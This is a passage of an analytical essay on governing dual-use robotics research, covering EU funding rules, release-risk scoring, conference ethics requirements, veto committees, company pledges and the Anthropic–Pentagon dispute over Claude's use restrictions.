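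Applicants must state whether their work might conflict with the civilian focus, involve items on the export-control list, or produce results that someone could misuse. If so, they explain how they will limit the risk, and ethics experts may examine the proposal and add conditions to the grant. Unlike an ordinary ethics board's review, this process covers projects without human participants, but it depends on what applicants notice and admit.

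The European Commission has been moving away from the civilian-only rule. In January 2024 it set out three options: keep and improve the existing arrangement, lift the restriction in parts of the next programme, or create a separate fund for dual-use research. In July 2025 it proposed a €175 billion programme for 2028 to 2034 that would allow support for dual-use work. The European Parliament and the member states must both agree to the change.

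If the restriction is removed, evaluators will have to rely more on the self-assessment. At present they can reject a swarm project because its purpose is military. Under a dual-use programme, that purpose might count in the project's favour, and evaluators would need another reason to object, such as a target profile that represents people.

### Refusing the money or refusing the terms

The best argument for refusing military funding is that it can compromise a department's independence, and the strength of that argument depends heavily on how much of the department's income is military. Suppose a robotics department has a research income of €10 million. If a defence ministry provides €300,000 of it, the department can reject a veto over publication and survive losing the contract. If the ministry provides €4 million, rejecting the veto could mean closing laboratories, and the head of department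 will be tempted to find the veto reasonable. A university that accepts military money could therefore cap the share of any department's income that comes from it. It should set the cap while the share is small and nobody's job depends on raising it.

Refusing military funding also protects researchers who object to military work. A doctoral student in a department that takes no defence contracts never has to tell a supervisor that they won't work on one. But a blanket rule also binds colleagues who think they have a duty to help a country under attack, a view that has probably become more common among European researchers since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A written right to decline a military project without penalty would protect the student and still let those colleagues take part, although the student would have to speak up.

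Opponents of civil clauses often say that refusing military funding violates academic freedom. Academic freedom protects a researcher's right to choose questions and publish the answers. It doesn't obviously include a right to any particular sponsor, and some universities already refuse tobacco money. The objection is stronger when a clause forbids a topic regardless of who funds it, as Bremen's wording could. The same objection applies to a government that compels universities to cooperate with the military, or forbids a university to adopt a policy its members want.

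National defence is a serious reason to do some military research. Simmons-Edler and colleagues concede that fully autonomous weapons could become a practical necessity if an aggressive power developed them and no other force could deter it, though they think this is far from guaranteed. But much of the research an army under attack wants from academics is on treating the wounded, securing radio links or clearing mines, and a university that refuses all military money gives up this work too.

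Another objection to refusing military funding is that the work may go somewhere worse. A contractor's laboratory may publish nothing and have no committee with outside members, so society might be better off if the research happened at a university. This is plausible for some projects, though evidence of how often it happens is hard to find. The argument also supports taking the money only if the scrutiny comes with it, because once a university accepts a veto, secret results and no review of the end use, the public learns no more than it would from the contractor.

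The source of a project's funding is a poor guide to how dangerous the research is. A rule against military funding would stop an army-funded trial of a treatment for gunners' hearing loss but allow a navigation package for cheap drones if a delivery company paid for it. The rule's great advantage is that anyone can apply it by reading the contract. A university large enough to run a competent review can probably do better by judging projects individually and refusing bad terms, such as a sponsor's veto or a commission to build the part of a weapon that selects human targets. A small university without a review committee, or one whose staff and students clearly don't want the work, has good reason to prefer the simple rule.

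## Limits on publication, release and later use

A robotics group that has finished a piece of work still has to decide how much to publish and on what terms, whoever paid for the work. The group has full control until it releases the work, and then it depends on the people who have copies to respect its wishes.

### Scoring the risk of a release

Righetti and Boulanin adapt a standard risk management method to this decision. The group first lists possible misuses, such as a terrorist attack or unwanted surveillance, then judges how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

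The likelihood of misuse depends on the subject, how mature the work is and how the group releases it. Even an expert may struggle with code that has no documentation. The severity of misuse depends on who or what would be harmed, how widely and for how long, and whether the misuse would cause the harm directly. Developers may judge these risks differently from the people who would be harmed, so Righetti and Boulanin want a range of people to take part in the assessment and the reasoning to be open to outsiders.

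The group can score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply them:

| | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood 1 | 1 (low) | 2 (low) | 3 (medium) |
| Likelihood 2 | 2 (low) | 4 (medium) | 6 (high) |
| Likelihood 3 | 3 (medium) | 6 (high) | 9 (high) |

It then weighs the risk against the benefits of openness and chooses a response. It can accept the risk and release the work as it is, avoid it by pausing or not publishing, or mitigate it by making misuse harder or less damaging. It can also "transfer" the risk by warning colleagues or alerting a government, although this only helps if somebody acts on the warning.

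A well-documented flight controller for small drones scores 3 for likelihood, because armed groups want such software and could install it at once. One improvised drone usually threatens a few people, which suggests a severity of 2 and an overall score of 6. An assessor who considers hundreds of drones might choose a severity of 3, which raises the overall score to 9. A theory paper on how a swarm stays together when members fail scores 1 for likelihood, because turning it into a weapon would take a great deal of engineering. Its severity is 3, because an armed swarm could kill many people, so its overall score is 3.

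The example shows a problem with the matrix. Its cells label a score of 3 as medium and 6 as high, but the key beneath it counts 3 as low and puts 6 in both the medium and the high band. The theory paper therefore needs either some special measures or none, depending on whether the group follows the cells or the key. Publishing it is the sensible choice, because the group could hardly restrict a proof without withholding it, and a weapon based on it would take years to develop.

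Multiplying the scores also gives a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score of 3. The flight controller scores at least 6 even if a dozen similar programs are already available for free, so a group that uses the matrix still has to ask what its own release would add.

### Between open and closed release

For work in the middle of the scale, Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a range of options. In a staged release, developers publish one part at a time and watch for misuse before publishing the next, as OpenAI did with its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The drone group might release its simulator first, then the code that stabilises the aircraft, and finally the code for navigating under jamming. Staged release works only if somebody can detect misuse. OpenAI could monitor people who used its later models through its own servers, but an armed group that downloads a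 flight controller has no reason to report how it uses the software.

With controlled access, developers give the code only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions. Companies that make synthetic genes already check their customers this way. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) favours access controls for AI research but lists several ways round them. Users can lie about their purpose, pass on a modified copy, or live in a country where the repository cannot enforce its terms. Controlled access can also shut out an honest student at a university the developers have never heard of.

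Developers can instead release a version with fewer functions, for example without the part that guides a drone towards an object when its radio link fails, but a skilled outsider can write the missing part. Geofencing, which stops a drone from flying in forbidden areas, is even weaker in open-source software because anyone who can read the code can delete the check. It takes longer to remove from a sealed commercial product. Researchers can also leave dangerous details out of a paper, but this makes its results harder for others to verify.

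A licence can forbid particular uses, such as weapons. If someone breaks the terms, the developers can revoke access, refuse updates, sue or blacklist them. These sanctions could worry a drone manufacturer that has a reputation, assets and a need for updates, but they mean little to an armed group. A government may not have much to fear either. In the United States, a copyright owner can generally claim compensation from the federal government for infringement but can't get a court to stop it.

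Copyright protects code but not the method behind it, so a company can read the paper and write its own version. If a developer adds a ban on weapons use, the licence no longer meets the usual definition of open source, which does not allow licences to exclude fields of use, and some contributors and software collections will stay away. Such a licence is still worth having for work that a group mainly shares with established companies, because it gives the group grounds to act when it learns of a breach, but it is a poor reason to release something that would otherwise be too dangerous to publish.

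### A roadmap for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin think most roboticists have never had to consider these choices, and they propose four kinds of action, the first of which is education. They would teach dual-use risk in core robotics courses, for instance when students design a robot for a particular application, because students may see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. Material already exists, including UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which explains to AI practitioners how their decisions about releasing work affect the risk of misuse.

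They would also reward risk assessment. Funders could require it, and conferences could have reviewers judge a serious assessment as a contribution in its own right. Prizes would be easier to introduce because they don't require agreement on a common standard. An even easier step is for supervisors to ask students about misuse in ordinary meetings.

The most contentious proposal is to moderate how high-risk material spreads. bioRxiv and medRxiv, where biologists and medical researchers post papers before peer review, screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks, but robotics has no equivalent. Professional bodies such as the IEEE's robotics society could grade research by risk, ask for screening or restricted access for higher-risk work, and keep unacceptable applications out of mainstream venues. Righetti and Boulanin recognise that companies or governments might use such a system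 as a pretext for closing off their research, and want clear rules to prevent this.

Under the same heading they suggest keeping a record of real cases of military use and misuse, listing the technology, place and application. This deserves to come first because anyone who fills in the risk matrix today has to guess likelihood from a few well-known examples. A record would give them a better basis, even though armies and armed groups would hide many cases.

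The last proposal is that the profession define red lines, or uses of robotics it considers off limits, and write them into licences and terms of use. Righetti and Boulanin expect agreement to be hard, given how long governments have argued about autonomous weapons, so they suggest that individuals and companies start by setting their own.

### Conference review and impact statements

Conferences can ask hundreds of research groups about misuse at once. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, which it replaced with a checklist the following year. Kaffee and colleagues have proposed a short checklist on dual use for language-technology conferences. The researchers they surveyed mostly thought about misuse when choosing a topic or writing a paper, and less after submitting it. The proposed checklist concentrates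 on the later stages because harms are often easier to identify once the software exists.

Security conferences now have firmer rules. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito compare the 2026 requirements of six leading conferences, all of which reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply. USENIX Security has the most extensive requirements. Researchers who submit papers there must identify the people their work affects, weigh benefits against harms, and describe their mitigations or list the harms they have left unmitigated.

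Happe and Cito also examined 54 papers, published between 2023 and 2026, on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks to test a system's defences. Of these, 57 per cent mentioned the risk of dual use, but only 15 per cent reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or advising defenders on how to resist attacks by AI. Counting general security advice raises that figure to about a third. By contrast, 91 per cent described how the researchers had protected their own experiment.

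Half of the papers came with public code or attack prompts. Of these, 70 per cent recognised dual use, compared with 44 per cent of the rest, so recognising the danger was not associated with withholding code or prompts.

The study measures what researchers wrote, so a team that kept its code private for safety reasons but didn't state those reasons would not count as having taken a countermeasure. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules and so can't show what effect the rules have. Happe and Cito doubt that the gap will close, because authors can meet most of the requirements by describing harms without preventing any. They cite an earlier analysis of the NeurIPS impact statements as evidence that introducing a norm doesn't by itself make researchers deal with harm.

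These figures are only an indirect guide to robotics. A program that breaks into computers is obviously open to misuse, yet 43 per cent of the papers didn't mention it. Someone who builds a crop-surveying drone has less reason to think of misuse, so robotics researchers probably recognise the risk less often. The available countermeasures differ too. A security researcher can tell a software company about a weakness and wait for a patch, or tell an AI provider which requests to block, but nobody can issue a patch against a small drone.

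Robotics conferences could still borrow Happe and Cito's idea of asking authors what concrete steps they have taken to prevent harm and which remaining harm they accept. But at a conference the question often comes too late, because many authors post their paper and code online before review, and a rejection doesn't remove them. A funder that asks the same question before a research group releases anything has a better chance of changing what the group does.

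### A veto over transfer and deployment

Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics statements fail because the people who write them have no authority to stop anything. They want institutions to have a formal veto over the transfer and deployment of research that poses a credible risk, such as use in autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. In principle, the veto would not cover inquiry or publication.

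Their sample university committee has eight members: three researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two representatives of communities that the technology might harm, and a lawyer. Five votes would block a project. The community representatives would vote on equal terms with the academics and be paid for their time. Researchers could appeal, and the committee would revisit each veto every year. Companies that license the research would have to accept limits on its use, report each year where they deploy it, and allow audits.

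Under one proposal, when a university receives a military grant, an administrator would write a risk memo within ten days and the committee would decide within thirty. If the committee missed the deadline, the grant would go ahead. A busy committee would approve grants without considering them, and anyone who wanted the money would have a reason to keep it busy. A university could fix this for the riskiest projects by holding their grants until the committee decides.

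Publication and transfer are harder to separate in robotics, because a group that posts its flight controller online publishes the code and transfers it to everyone at once. Sahoo and colleagues deal with public releases mainly through licence terms and access controls, which have weaknesses they list. Some of their sample rules also require committee review before publication, which is hard to reconcile with the promise not to interfere with publication. The veto would work best on a licence or partnership with a named company, which the university can still refuse to sign.

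An appendix contains a toy model of why ethics without a veto fails. Suppose *n* actors, such as a laboratory, a licensing office and a company, stand between the research and its use. They share responsibility equally, and each additional actor cooperates with probability α. The enforceable share of responsibility, ρ, is

ρ = α^(n−1) ÷ n

With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 0.13.

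The model also gives each institution a level of restraint, *r*, between 0 and 1. An institution gains funding by showing less restraint than its competitors, gains some prestige by showing more, and pays a cost that rises with the square of its restraint. At the default values, the level at which no institution wants to change is 0.15. Harm then depends on both quantities and on *D*, the thoroughness of the ethics documentation:

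harm = 100 × (1 − D × ρ × r)

Even with perfect documentation (*D* = 1), harm falls only from 100 to about 98.

To add a veto, Sahoo and colleagues set enforceability (ρ) to 1 and restraint (*r*) to whatever level the committee enforces. If that level is 0.9, harm drops to 10. If restraint is 0.9 but enforceability stays at 0.13, harm is still about 88. The model clearly illustrates how much enforcement matters, but it assumes that the veto is enforced and includes no reason for a company or an army to obey it.

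Sahoo and colleagues cite inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ethics boards for research on human subjects, and export controls as precedents, and these provide some evidence that binding controls can work. All three are backed by law, but Sahoo and colleagues propose to start with contracts, grant conditions and repository rules, without new treaties or government powers. A university might well enforce a contract against a drone company, but it would find this much harder against its own country's defence ministry, which is a likely customer for the work.

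### Company pledges

Robot manufacturers have more control than universities over who gets their products. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose robots and calling for regulation. They did not object to the existing technology that governments use for defence. Righetti and Boulanin consider such efforts very narrow.

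These companies can partly enforce the pledge by refusing a sale, withholding updates or ending a customer's support. But a buyer can still mount a gun on a robot it already owns. Open Robotics has even less control over ROS, the open-source robot software it helped develop, because people can download and use it without permission. ROS also has a military version.

In 2018, after employee protests over Project Maven, Google published principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people. It said it would continue to work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity. In February 2025 it removed the passage on weapons. Two senior Google executives argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should cooperate on national security.

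That is a serious argument, and a company may sincerely change its mind as the world becomes more dangerous. But the pledge lasted less than seven years, and nobody outside Google had any right to enforce it. A laboratory that had shared work with Google because of the pledge would have needed the same restriction in its own contract to enforce it.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

Anthropic did have contractual limits, and its dispute with the US government is a harder test of whether a restriction can last. In 2024, the Defense Department began using Anthropic's AI model Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but continued to prohibit "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

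Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, based on the later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that the president had meanwhile told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

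Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. National security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). But the ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

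In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, under a separate law on procurement security. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The full court had not agreed to rehear the case by 20 November, but Morse thought it probably would (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

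Thayer (2026), supporting the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an armed force can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The concern is reasonable, because officers need to know that software will work in the middle of an operation, and voters did not choose Anthropic to set defence policy. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject the company's terms and buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to bar the company's products from defence contractors' work as well.

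Anthropic never agreed to the two uses, but it is much less clear that its limits prevented either one. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work off Anthropic. The refusal led to months of work for the department and lost Anthropic a customer. It could have achieved more if the other suppliers had insisted on the same limits.

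A robotics laboratory would be in an even weaker position. Anthropic can change its model or stop supplying new versions, and the appeals court accepted that this power made it a risk to the department. A laboratory that has posted its flight controller online has no such power, so an army can take the software without negotiating or making threats. The laboratory could keep the power by running the software on its own servers, but a drone that must work without a radio link can't depend on a server.

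The Pentagon demanded the right to any *lawful* use, which also shows how a restriction could bind a government that wants the technology. If American law or a treaty had prohibited the uses that Anthropic refused, the contract clause would not have permitted them, whichever company supplied the model.
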